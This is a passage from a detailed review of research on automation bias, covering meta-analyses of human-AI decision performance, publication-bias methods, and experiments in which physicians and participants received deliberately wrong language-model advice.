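The cockpit, imaging and prescribing experiments measured what people did when an aid was wrong. The largest meta-analyses test whether people do better overall with an aid. They average over cases where the aid was right and cases where it was wrong, so they measure net benefit rather than automation bias.

### How a net benefit can hide a loss

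The net effect of an aid on accuracy depends on how often it is right and how much its advice helps or harms:

net change = (share of correct advice × gain) − (share of wrong advice × loss)

The gain is the rise in accuracy when the advice is correct, and the loss is the fall in accuracy when it is wrong, both compared with no advice. Suppose an aid is right in 90% of cases, where it raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, and wrong in 10%, where it lowers accuracy by 30 points. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 30 = 10.5 points. A trial that reported only overall accuracy would show the 10.5-point improvement but not the 30-point loss when the aid is wrong.

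An aid with a gain of 12 points and a loss of 3 would have the same net benefit (0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 3 = 10.5), although wrong advice does ten times as much harm with the first aid as with the second. To tell the two apart, researchers have to report the effects of correct and wrong advice separately.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) split the results of ten datasets by whether the AI was right or wrong. The data cover about 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. The published comparisons imply that its advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. That works out to a net gain of about 3 points, because people received more than three times as much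 correct advice as wrong advice.

A change in how an aid presents its advice can also improve overall performance while making people more likely to follow wrong advice. In an experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants followed 67.8% of its correct advice with one interface and 77.4% with another, but they rejected only 35.4% of its wrong advice with the second interface, compared with 43.8% with the first. Weighted by how often the AI was right and wrong, the rate of appropriate responses was about 5 percentage points higher with the second interface.

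Following wrong advice does not always lower accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes results for 76 questions that an AI got wrong. Participants given one form of assistance adopted the AI's suggestion on these questions 61% of the time, a rate that suggests strong automation bias, but their accuracy was 5.3 points higher than that of people without assistance. The difference was not statistically significant. The questions were so hard that only about a quarter of the assisted answers were right. People working alone also got few right, so wrong advice could not lower accuracy much.

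### Decision support in medicine

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled controlled trials of on-screen tools that prompt doctors during ordinary work, for example to vaccinate a patient or order a test. The 108 studies with usable data contained 122 trials and about 1.2 million patients. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 7.6). The median share in the control groups was 39.4%, so a typical system would raise that share to about 45%.

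This outcome is a poor guide to automation bias because it measures whether patients received the care that the software recommended. If the software recommends a drug that is unsuitable for a particular patient and the doctor prescribes it, a trial that judges care by the software's rule would count this commission error as an improvement. Kwan and colleagues also excluded imaging aids and simulated patients, so their analysis leaves out most kinds of experiment in which researchers have planted errors.

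In the thirty trials that reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, the median improvement was only 0.3 points. Much of the recommended care is only weakly connected to these results, so the small improvement does not necessarily mean the advice was bad.

More than half of the patients in a typical trial still did not receive the recommended care. Kwan and colleagues suggest that alert fatigue may be one reason, because clinicians can become less receptive to warnings they see repeatedly. Ignoring an aid too often is the opposite of automation bias, and both can occur in the same hospital.

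The trials' results varied widely (I² was 76%). Kwan and colleagues call this heterogeneity extreme and say that pooling such results is generally inadvisable. In a quarter of the trials, the improvement was between 10 and 62 points. Effects were larger in pediatric care and where fewer patients had already been receiving the recommended care, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation.

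Systems that required doctors to give a reason for declining the advice had effects 4.8 points larger than other systems (interval 0.1 to 9.6). This requirement could also make doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, but this would not show up in the pooled outcome.

A 2021 systematic review examined 37 studies of diagnostic aids that use machine learning, all of which interpreted medical images. The reviewers considered the studies too varied to pool, so they counted results. Of the 107 results tested for significance, 54 showed an increase in the measure, 4 a decrease and 49 no clear change. An increase usually meant better performance, but two of the increases and two of the decreases were in reading time. In the six studies with realistic clinical conditions, 16 of the 20 results tested for significance showed no clear change.

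Counting significant results is a weak method when studies are small. At least half of these studies had four or fewer clinicians, so many of those that found no clear change could have missed a real benefit or harm.

Specificity fell more often than sensitivity, in 6 of 28 evaluations compared with 1 of 32, including results that were not tested for significance. As in the older computer-aided detection studies, the cause could be misleading marks or a greater readiness to call any image abnormal.

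### People with AI against people or AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked beyond medicine. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 74 eligible papers among 5,126. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effects. Each experiment had to report how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

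Vaccaro and colleagues tested for two main effects: "human augmentation", where people with AI do better than people alone, and "human-AI synergy", where people with AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone. The baseline for synergy is therefore whichever of the two did better on average.

One of the included papers illustrates the difference. People classified 81% of bird images correctly on their own, the AI classified 73%, and people with the AI reached 90%, which is both augmentation and synergy. On a second task, detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% on their own, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. This is augmentation without synergy, because the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points but was 4 points more accurate alone.

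Many experiments contributed several effects, for example by comparing several versions of an AI with the same control group. Because such effects are not independent, Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model:

observed effect = overall mean + experiment's deviation + effect's own deviation + sampling error

All effects from one experiment share the same experiment-level deviation, which allows experiments to differ from each other. Each effect has its own deviation as well, which allows for real differences within an experiment, such as between two versions of an AI. The researchers also adjusted the standard errors to account for control groups that several effects shared, and they applied the Hartung-Knapp method.

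| Comparison | Pooled g | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 93.8% |
| People with AI against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 97.7% |

On average, people performed better with AI than without it, but the combination performed worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. These averages are a weak guide to how any particular system will perform. The published variances imply a prediction interval of about −0.6 to 1.9 for the combination compared with people alone. Compared with the better of the two, the interval is about −2.4 to 1.9, so a new experiment could plausibly show anything from a very large loss to a very large gain.

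Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for moderators, which are features of the experiments that go with larger or smaller effects.

| Subgroup | Effects | g against people alone | g against the better of the two (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Choosing an answer or estimating a number | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
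| Creating content | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| AI explained its output | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| No explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

The largest difference depends on who was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This may be true, but part of the difference comes from how the baseline is defined. When people are better alone, "the better of the two" is people alone, so both columns describe the same comparison. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed these 121 effects separately, both figures came to 0.39. When the AI is better alone, the combination is compared with the AI, which is a higher baseline than people alone. Choosing whichever average was higher also sets the baseline slightly too high, because chance will have raised some of the higher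 averages.

Combinations did significantly better against this baseline when people were creating content, such as text or images, than when they were making decisions (p = 0.006), although the creation tasks on their own showed no clear gain. Neither explanations nor telling people how confident the AI was made a significant difference. Participants' expertise also made no significant difference overall, even though experience had a large effect on responses to wrong advice in the mammography experiment.

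Results improved over time, from g = −0.56 in 2020 papers to 0.11 in 2023 papers. They were better with deep learning, which uses large neural networks (−0.02), than with simpler models (−0.59). Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately, so their analysis cannot show whether newer AI, different tasks or better experiments caused the improvement.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, decided which were eligible and extracted the numbers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (pooled g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). I² was above 92% for both comparisons.

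The second figure is based on only 171 effects, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. The analysis also combines accuracy with outcomes such as speed and creative quality, so a positive effect could mean that people finished sooner but made just as many mistakes.

Results in health care are similar. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they considered one after the other. This fits the trial in which early diagnostic suggestions seemed to help GPs more than suggestions given after their first answer.

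### Too much reliance or too little

People can fall short of the better performer by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice, so the figure of −0.23 does not by itself show automation bias. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. People alone are right in 70, and they find the AI's 20 mistakes no harder than the other cases. Two groups then use the AI: a credulous group that accepts nearly all its advice and a sceptical group that often overrules it.

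| | Credulous group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the 80 cases with correct advice | 75 | 64 |
| Right answers in the 20 cases with wrong advice | 1 | 12 |
| Total right answers | 76 | 76 |
| Compared with people alone (70) | +6 | +6 |
| Compared with the AI alone (80) | −4 | −4 |
| Accuracy lost when the advice is wrong | 65 points | 10 points |

Both groups would show the same augmentation and the same lack of synergy, although wrong advice harms the credulous group far more. The reason is that people's accuracy with an AI depends on two kinds of disagreement with it:

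accuracy with AI = AI's accuracy + wrong advice corrected − correct advice spoiled

"Corrected" and "spoiled" are shares of all cases. Spoiling correct advice means overruling it with a wrong answer. The credulous group corrects 1 mistake and spoils 5 right answers, while the sceptical group corrects 12 and spoils 16.

People who accepted every suggestion would perform exactly as well as the AI. When the AI alone outperforms people alone, complete automation bias would therefore produce a synergy of zero, which is better than the −0.54 that Vaccaro and colleagues found in such cases. The negative result means that people replaced correct advice with wrong answers more often than they corrected wrong advice. They may have left errors uncorrected because they trusted the AI too much, but they may also have rejected correct advice because they didn't trust it enough.

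When people working alone outperform the AI, a negative result means that the AI made their answers worse on balance, and harmful reliance is a likely explanation. But the pooled result for experiments of this kind was positive.

In the ten datasets from *Beyond AI advice*, relying too little on AI was a larger problem than relying too much. The AI correctly contradicted people's own judgment in 21% of cases, and they adopted its answer in only 34% of those. It wrongly contradicted them in 13% of cases, and they kept their right answer in 80% of those. People therefore lost about 14 right answers per 100 cases by ignoring good advice and about 3 by following bad advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice well enough and take too little advice overall.

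Across the whole experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to a right answer, they would have been right in only about 64% of trials, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

A positive result does not rule out automation bias either. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) classify each decision by whether the person's own judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were right. In one of the eight patterns, the person is right at first but decides wrongly after wrong advice. Using this scheme and seven clinical case studies, they show that people and AI together can outperform either alone despite automation bias, as long as they tend to make different mistakes and correct enough of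 each other's.

Campagner and colleagues also describe a "dominance trap", in which an AI that is much better than its users discourages them from correcting it. This could help explain why human-AI combinations did worse, relative to the better of the two working alone, when the AI outperformed the human. Testing this would require separate results for correct and wrong advice, which the pooled effects do not contain.

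### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in a separate paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, that most experiments gave participants little opportunity to learn this. They recoded all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants see the correct answers as they work. Those 10 papers supplied 98 of the 370 effects. The typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice.

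Results tended to be better with feedback. The table gives the pooled g relative to whichever performed better, people or AI, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals).

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| AI explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

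These estimates come from a model that also adjusts for possible publication bias. The intervals are wide, and both results with feedback are compatible with no synergy. Across all experiments, the evidence that feedback matters is weak: the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback has an effect as if it has none. The evidence is much stronger among experiments with explanations, where the ratio is 21, but only 24 effects in that group involved feedback. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

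None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so the analysis compares experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original moderators added in turn, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. This makes some simple alternative explanations less likely, but the researchers describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback.

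Feedback could also improve overall performance without reducing automation bias. In three studies with trial-level data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they received informative signals about its performance. People who learn only that an AI is usually right will accept more of its correct advice and probably more of its mistakes. To get better at rejecting mistakes, they would have to learn which cases the AI tends to get wrong, and an AI that is right 90% of the time would make only about three mistakes in a session of 30 cases.

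Experiments without feedback may also be closer to some kinds of real work. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a scan may not find out for months, if ever. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

Their recoding also shows where evidence on automation bias might already exist. For 114 of the 370 effects, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, so the original researchers could have counted negative switches. A meta-analyst could pool those counts if the researchers released each participant's answers, but Berger and colleagues found few public datasets of this kind.

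## Publication bias and variation between studies

Few of the researchers who could have counted negative switches have released the data needed to count them. A meta-analysis pools only reported results, so its average will be wrong if the unreported results differ from them. Publication bias, the best-known form of this problem, occurs when some results are more likely than others to be published.

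### What a funnel plot can show

A funnel plot is a graph with one dot for each study. The horizontal axis shows the effect and the vertical axis shows the standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter more widely around the average than large ones, so the dots should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with unimpressive results stay unpublished, one of the bottom corners will be empty and the pooled effect will be too large.

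Brini and Leung warn that a lopsided funnel plot shows only that smaller studies report larger effects. Missing studies could explain this, but smaller studies may also be less rigorous or recruit people in whom the effect really is larger.

Goddard drew a funnel plot of her four clinical studies, but only for information. Four studies are too few to show a recognisable shape, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten. The two most precise studies have risk ratios of 1.24 and 1.19, and the two least precise have 1.31 and 1.57. Missing small studies would produce this pattern. Egger's test, the usual check for asymmetry, fits a line relating each study's effect to its standard error. At a standard error of zero, the line for these four studies gives a risk ratio of 1.02, or almost no effect. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.60, and the slope is not statistically significant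 (p = 0.17). Counting only the misread ECGs in Southern and Arnsten's trial, instead of misreadings and treatment decisions together, raises the estimate from 1.02 to 1.19.

The pattern may be unrelated to missing studies. Hillson and colleagues' result is the most precise because the doctors in their study made many errors, which also limited how large its risk ratio could be.

Missing studies could still change the result of such a small analysis considerably. One unpublished trial as precise as Hillson's, with a risk ratio of 1, would lower the pooled ratio from 1.26 to about 1.19, and two such trials would lower it to about 1.15.

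### Which way the distortions push

Whether unpublished studies make automation bias look larger or smaller depends on why researchers ran them. Suppose an aid is right in 70% of cases and raises accuracy by 15 points when it is right. Overall accuracy rises by 7.5 points if the aid's wrong advice lowers accuracy by 10 points, but by only 1.5 if it lowers accuracy by 30. When researchers publish mainly the trials in which an aid helped, trials of the more harmful aids tend to go unpublished, and the published estimates of harm from wrong advice are too low. This selection is weak for very reliable aids, because the same difference in harm changes overall accuracy by one point rather than six when an aid is right 95% of the time.

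Researchers who set out to study automation bias have the opposite incentive. An experiment in which people ignored wrong advice makes a less striking paper. If such experiments went unpublished, the published losses would be larger than the true ones.

A second distortion arises when researchers publish a study but leave out some of its outcomes. Goddard found that automation bias was usually an incidental result in trials that tested whether an aid helped, and researchers running such a trial can choose whether to report separately the cases where the aid gave wrong advice. A developer might leave these cases out because they make the product look bad, which would hide harm. An independent researcher might mention them only when accuracy fell sharply, which would make the harm seem larger than it is.

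Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) report in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, an earlier version of their paper on feedback, that Vaccaro's team had to exclude many studies from the largest meta-analysis in this field because the studies lacked some of the necessary performance figures. This left mostly research on human-computer interaction from after 2020.

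The third distortion is the choice of task, which probably usually exaggerates the effect. Researchers need participants to make enough errors to measure, so they have reason to choose automation mistakes that are easy to miss. *AI can mislead radiologists* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2026) describes a breast-imaging experiment in which investigators, without telling the radiologists, moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. Real software makes both plausible and absurd mistakes, and radiologists would reject many of the absurd ones.

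A study's choice of task can also leave part of the effect unmeasured. Kahn and colleagues list as a limitation that their aircraft task measured only commission errors. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that, even without publication bias, the experiments they pooled may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. Berger's team recoded those experiments and found that all 370 effects came from artificial settings and that participants never had to manage several tasks at once.

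A funnel plot can reveal only distortions that affect small studies more than large ones. If researchers generally choose tasks that are likely to mislead people, large studies will also show inflated effects, and the plot can look symmetrical.

### Whether bias could explain a negative result

Vaccaro and colleagues drew funnel plots for both of their main comparisons. The plot comparing people using AI with the better of people or AI alone was roughly symmetrical, and two statistical tests detected no clear asymmetry. Both tests detected asymmetry in the plot comparing people using AI with people alone, where the slope in Egger's test was 1.96 (95% interval 0.76 to 3.16). In the usual form of the test, this slope means that a study with a standard error of 0.3 tends to report a Hedges' g about 0.4 higher than a study with a standard error of 0.1.

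The average benefit of g = 0.64 over people alone may therefore be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that many researchers and journals are mainly interested in whether AI improves human performance. They did not correct the figure because the available methods can overcorrect. Some of the asymmetry may come from the formula for the standard error of g, which includes g itself. With 50 people in each group, the standard error is 0.20 when g is 0 and about 0.24 when g is 2, so larger benefits have larger standard errors even if no study is missing.

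Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that publication bias is unlikely to have caused their negative average effect (g = −0.23 for people and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone). They expect any such bias to favour studies in which the combination produced a gain.

This argument is reasonable for overall performance but does not apply to studies of automation bias. In those studies, a large loss of accuracy is the striking result, so publication bias would make the average loss look larger. The argument is stronger for losses that a reviewer extracts from trials meant to show that an aid helps, because the researchers had little reason to exaggerate harm. Goddard's review included many such trials, but her quality checklist gave extra points to papers that reported automation bias, which partly removes this protection.

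### Averaging over models with and without bias

Berger's team reanalysed the same 370 effects without first deciding whether publication bias was present. Their method, robust Bayesian model averaging, has four steps:

1. Set up many models with different combinations of assumptions, such as whether there is an average effect, whether feedback matters, and whether there is publication bias. In some of the bias models, journals publish statistically significant results more readily. In others, effects grow with the standard error, as in Egger's test, and the model estimates what a perfectly precise study would find.
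2. Give each assumption a starting probability. Berger's team started with a 50% chance that there was publication bias.
3. Check how well each model accounts for the data, and raise or lower its probability accordingly.
4. Average the models' estimates, giving more weight to the more probable models.

Averaging the models means the analyst does not have to rely on a single assumption about publication bias. For example, if a model that assumes no publication bias has a 60% probability and gives an effect of −0.30, and a model that assumes publication bias has a 40% probability and gives −0.10, the averaged effect is −0.22.

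In the main analysis, the probability of publication bias rose only from 50% to 55%, so the data provide little evidence either way. The averaged effect was −0.03, much closer to zero than Vaccaro's −0.23, but this difference does not show that publication bias produced the original result. The new figure is the midpoint between experiments with and without feedback, so it counts the two groups equally even though those without feedback supplied 272 of the 370 effects. Models in which that midpoint is exactly zero also received 78% of the weight, which pulls the average towards zero.

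In their published settings, Berger and colleagues set the expected direction to negative, so their one-sided bias models allow for journals favouring results in which the combination did worse. Vaccaro and colleagues thought that journals would favour gains. The reanalysis is therefore a useful check on whether publication bias exaggerated the loss, but a weak check on whether it understated the loss.

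Applying this method to automation bias would require many more published effects than Goddard's four. The method also relies on patterns that selection leaves in p-values and standard errors, so it cannot recover unreported results on wrong advice or correct for the choice of tasks.

### An I² of 0% and an I² above 90%

Goddard's I² was 0%, while Vaccaro and colleagues found 93.8% and 97.7% in their two comparisons. These values are compatible because the two analyses pooled different kinds of studies and measured different effects. Goddard pooled four clinical experiments, three of them on reading ECGs, and looked only at cases where the advice was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues measured performance over all cases, in experiments on tasks as varied as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. The AI's accuracy also varied between experiments, which alone would make its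 overall benefit vary. Berger's team reanalysed the comparison with the better of people or AI alone and estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1 on the scale of g, nearly five times the average loss of 0.23.

Goddard's I² of 0% is also very uncertain. With four studies, the usual 95% interval around that value extends to about 85%. Even if the true risk ratios in studies like hers mostly ranged from 1.04 (almost no increase in errors) to 1.54 (about 50% more errors), four studies as precise as hers would produce an I² of 0% roughly 40% of the time.

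Neither figure measures how much automation bias varies in general, because Vaccaro's percentages concern the net benefit of AI and Goddard's figure comes from too narrow a group of studies. Individual experiments are better evidence that the harm varies widely. Their risk ratios range from about 1.6 for missing drug alerts to 13.6 in the simulated cockpit, although much of that spread reflects different starting error rates.

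### Crowd workers, experts and realistic tasks

Some of the variation may come from who takes part and how much they care about the task. Ziadeh and Knoche's *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments on explainable AI, which gives users reasons for its recommendations. It reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not, and sorts the studies by participants and task.

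| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Online crowd workers, on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise | 5 | 0 |
| People with relevant expertise, on tasks unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts, on tasks like their own work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The counts are approximate, because the first column adds up to ten instead of nine and the survey's list of the nine studies cites one paper twice, but the pattern is still suggestive. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, and someone guessing whether a stranger will reoffend loses nothing by accepting the AI's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the reported automation bias could come from participants who had no incentive to check the AI's answers.

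The evidence for this explanation is thin. If the counts in the table are right, a difference this large between realistic expert studies and the rest would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict uncertain future events, which is harder than judging something they can verify, so task difficulty could explain part of the pattern. A study that reports no automation bias may also have had too few experts to detect it.

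The effect can also be large among experts doing realistic tasks. Bond and colleagues (2018) asked 30 doctors to interpret ECGs. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists' accuracy was 37 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathology experts is not directly comparable because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the AI was right.

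A direct test would randomly vary the reward for accuracy while keeping the participants and task the same. Comparing existing experiments is a poor substitute because papers do not always report incentives. Berger's team found that 141 of Vaccaro's 370 effects came from participants who received performance-based rewards and 88 from participants who received no incentive. For the other 141, the papers gave no information about incentives.

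The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, reports that automation bias appears to vary with task, interface and accountability. Experimental evidence for an effect of accountability is mixed. In Kupfer and colleagues' 2023 study of staff selection, participants checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when told that it could make errors, but emphasising their responsibility for the decision made no significant difference.

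### Reviews and pooled estimates since 2012

Kupfer's and Bond's experiments are among the 35 studies that Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. The studies appeared between January 2015 and April 2025 and had 19,774 participants in total. Eleven concerned health care, and others covered defence, finance, public administration and recruitment. Romeo and Conti described the results in words and did not calculate a pooled effect.

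They do not explain this choice, but the differences between the studies' measures would alone have made a meaningful average difficult. The most common measure was how often people agreed with wrong advice. Some researchers counted how often people changed their answer to match the AI's, and others used "weight of advice", which is how far someone's estimate moves towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A person who first estimates 40, sees a suggestion of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Converting these measures into a common effect would require each participant's answers, or at least separate results for correct and wrong advice.

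Three of the 35 papers challenge the idea that automation bias is a distinct phenomenon. They cover police officers' assessments of incidents, mental health diagnoses, and decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants tended to accept advice that fitted their existing beliefs and doubt advice that did not, which is closer to confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti reply that people sometimes follow wrong advice even when they say they distrust the AI. Both biases could occur together, and a study could separate them by including wrong advice that contradicts people's first judgment.

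Romeo and Conti's count of three dissenting papers out of 35 is not a reliable measure of how often automation bias fails to appear. They searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which researchers are more likely to use when they have found the bias. They also excluded preprints, conference papers and theses. Theses are a good place to look for null results because doctoral students usually have to submit one whatever they find. Romeo and Conti acknowledge that their database search missed several relevant studies, some of which they added from reference lists and their own files.

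Only one pooled estimate of the effect of wrong advice appears to have followed Goddard's. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology*, a poster presented in May 2026, combines five studies of mammograms, chest X-rays and MRI scans from a PubMed search covering the previous ten years. The pooled odds ratio is 4.89 (95% interval 2.14 to 11.18). If radiologists err in 20% of cases in the comparison condition, this ratio implies that they err in about 55% of cases when given wrong advice (95% interval 35% to 74%).

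Goddard's four studies give an odds ratio of only 1.68, but the poster's pooled figure probably measures something different. The poster's main example is the inexperienced group in the mammography experiment, which compared wrong suggestions with correct ones instead of with no advice. If the poster's other studies used the same comparison, its pooled figure also includes the lost benefit of correct advice.

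The poster's abstract reports no I², prediction interval or test for publication bias. The wide confidence interval suggests that the five results differed considerably. With the same standard error but the larger multiplier that the Hartung-Knapp method uses for five studies, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 16. The result is fairly good evidence that radiologists do worse with wrong AI advice than in the comparison condition, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

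## Experiments with language models

Nearly all the pooled evidence on wrong advice comes from aids that give an alert, a mark on an image or a short verdict. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, write their advice in ordinary sentences, can give reasons for it, and answer questions about almost anything. Automation bias might also occur with these models, the same factors might strengthen or weaken it, and its size might be similar. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because people could follow a chatbot's mistakes for the same reasons they follow an older aid's, but much more or less often.

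### Physicians with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which Qazi and colleagues planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to physicians. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians had error-free recommendations, while the other half had recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. According to the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers meant the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but recognisable to a trained doctor.

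Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group whose advice included errors. After adjustment, the group with errors scored 14.0 percentage points lower (95% interval 9.1 to 18.9, or 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with errors.

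These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had good advice. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, it would average about 28 points on those cases. This estimate is an inference and could be too high or too low. Physicians who spotted an error might have begun to doubt the good recommendations too, which would spread the loss over more cases. They might also have become more careful and done better on the cases with good advice, which would make the loss on the flawed ones larger than estimated.

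The figure also depends on how many physicians looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If scores on the flawed cases did not drop among the others, the drop among those who consulted it would be about 40 points.

*Trust or Verify?*, another entry for the trial, uses the gap between the groups to measure automation bias. But nobody in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to automation bias, but the training may still have helped, since there were no untrained physicians for comparison.

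Qazi's follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings. This time all 72 physicians, who were also trained in AI, had access to ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the difference on those cases would be about 15 points.

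The overall score does not show whether the warnings helped physicians reject wrong advice or accept good advice. The method may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. Each case's rating was averaged across three language models from different families. These models had a good chance of detecting an error a researcher had inserted, but they might make the same mistakes ChatGPT made on its own, and the light would then be green.

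### Comparisons with no AI

Experiments in which some people had no AI provide better evidence that wrong advice from a language model does harm. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reported three such experiments with 1,372 participants. They used seven puzzles for which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In a well-known example, five machines take five minutes to make five parts, and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 parts. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100.

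In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. The choice was random, so the puzzles with wrong advice were no harder than the rest.

People without AI were right 45.8% of the time. People with AI were right 71.0% of the time when it gave the correct answer and 31.5% when it gave the wrong one. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and correct advice raised it by about 25. The drop was 36% of the 39.5-point gap between correct and wrong advice, compared with 41% in the experiment on prescribing alerts. If the share was similar in Qazi's first trial, wrong advice would have lowered the physicians' accuracy on the flawed cases by 10 to 12 points, not the full 28. This estimate is rough because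 the share depends on how well people do without AI.

The 14-point loss understates the effect on people who read the advice, because participants opened the chat on only 53% of the puzzles with wrong advice. If those who left it closed did as well as people without AI, the loss among those who opened it was about 27 points. Shaw and Nave's second experiment gives some support for this assumption, since participants who used the assistant at most once did about as well as on a puzzle without it.

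When people opened the chat and the assistant was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This rate is a poor measure of harm, because the assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and people without AI were wrong more than half the time. Many of those who followed the assistant would have given the same answer anyway, which is Goddard's objection to this measure.

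Combining all three experiments, Shaw and Nave report that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the AI was right than when it was wrong. This figure needs care because it is an odds ratio, from a model that compares the odds for the same person on the same puzzle. In the first experiment, accuracy was 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a ratio of about 2.3. The odds ratio calculated directly from those percentages is 5.3.

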